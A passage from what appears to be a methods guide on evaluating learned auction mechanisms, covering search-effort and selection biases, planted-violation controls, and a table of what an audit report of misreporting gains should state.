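Equal search effort can still favour a system that is harder to search. The evaluator can test for this by planting similar violations in both systems. If the search finds one and misses the other, the comparison is unreliable. Running every available type of search on both systems also helps.

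Picking the best of many trained systems creates another bias. A designer who trains 20 mechanisms and keeps the one with the lowest estimated violation may be choosing one whose violations the search failed to find. Running a new search on the chosen mechanism and scoring it on new profiles can correct some of this bias. To compare training methods, the designer should also train new mechanisms. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) tries 50 settings for each method and game, then retrains the best five with ten new random seeds. *EMAgnet* (2026) gives each method the same tuning budget, but notes that more resources might improve any of them.

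### What to report

A report should contain enough detail for a reader to judge how hard the evaluator searched. For the invented audit, it would state:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Average interim gain from misreporting, for one bidder |
| Prior | Two independent values, uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Deviator and its information | Network that sees only its own value and chooses a bid |
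| Search budget | Five restarts of up to 400,000 auctions, plus a grid of 50 bids for each of 20 value ranges |
| Controls | 0.075 where the true gain is 0.083, and 0.001 where it is zero; found an easy planted lie |
| Held-out result | 0.020 ± 0.004, from 25,000 auctions with each type of bid |
| Failed searches | Two restarts gained nothing; the grid gained 0.014 |
| Upper bound | None |

The evaluator should also publish the frozen mechanism, the code and the winning deviation where possible. Carlini and colleagues mention a review of published defences in which rebuilding the systems took five times as long as testing them. Anyone with the original files can confirm the lower bound by replaying the deviation, without repeating the search.
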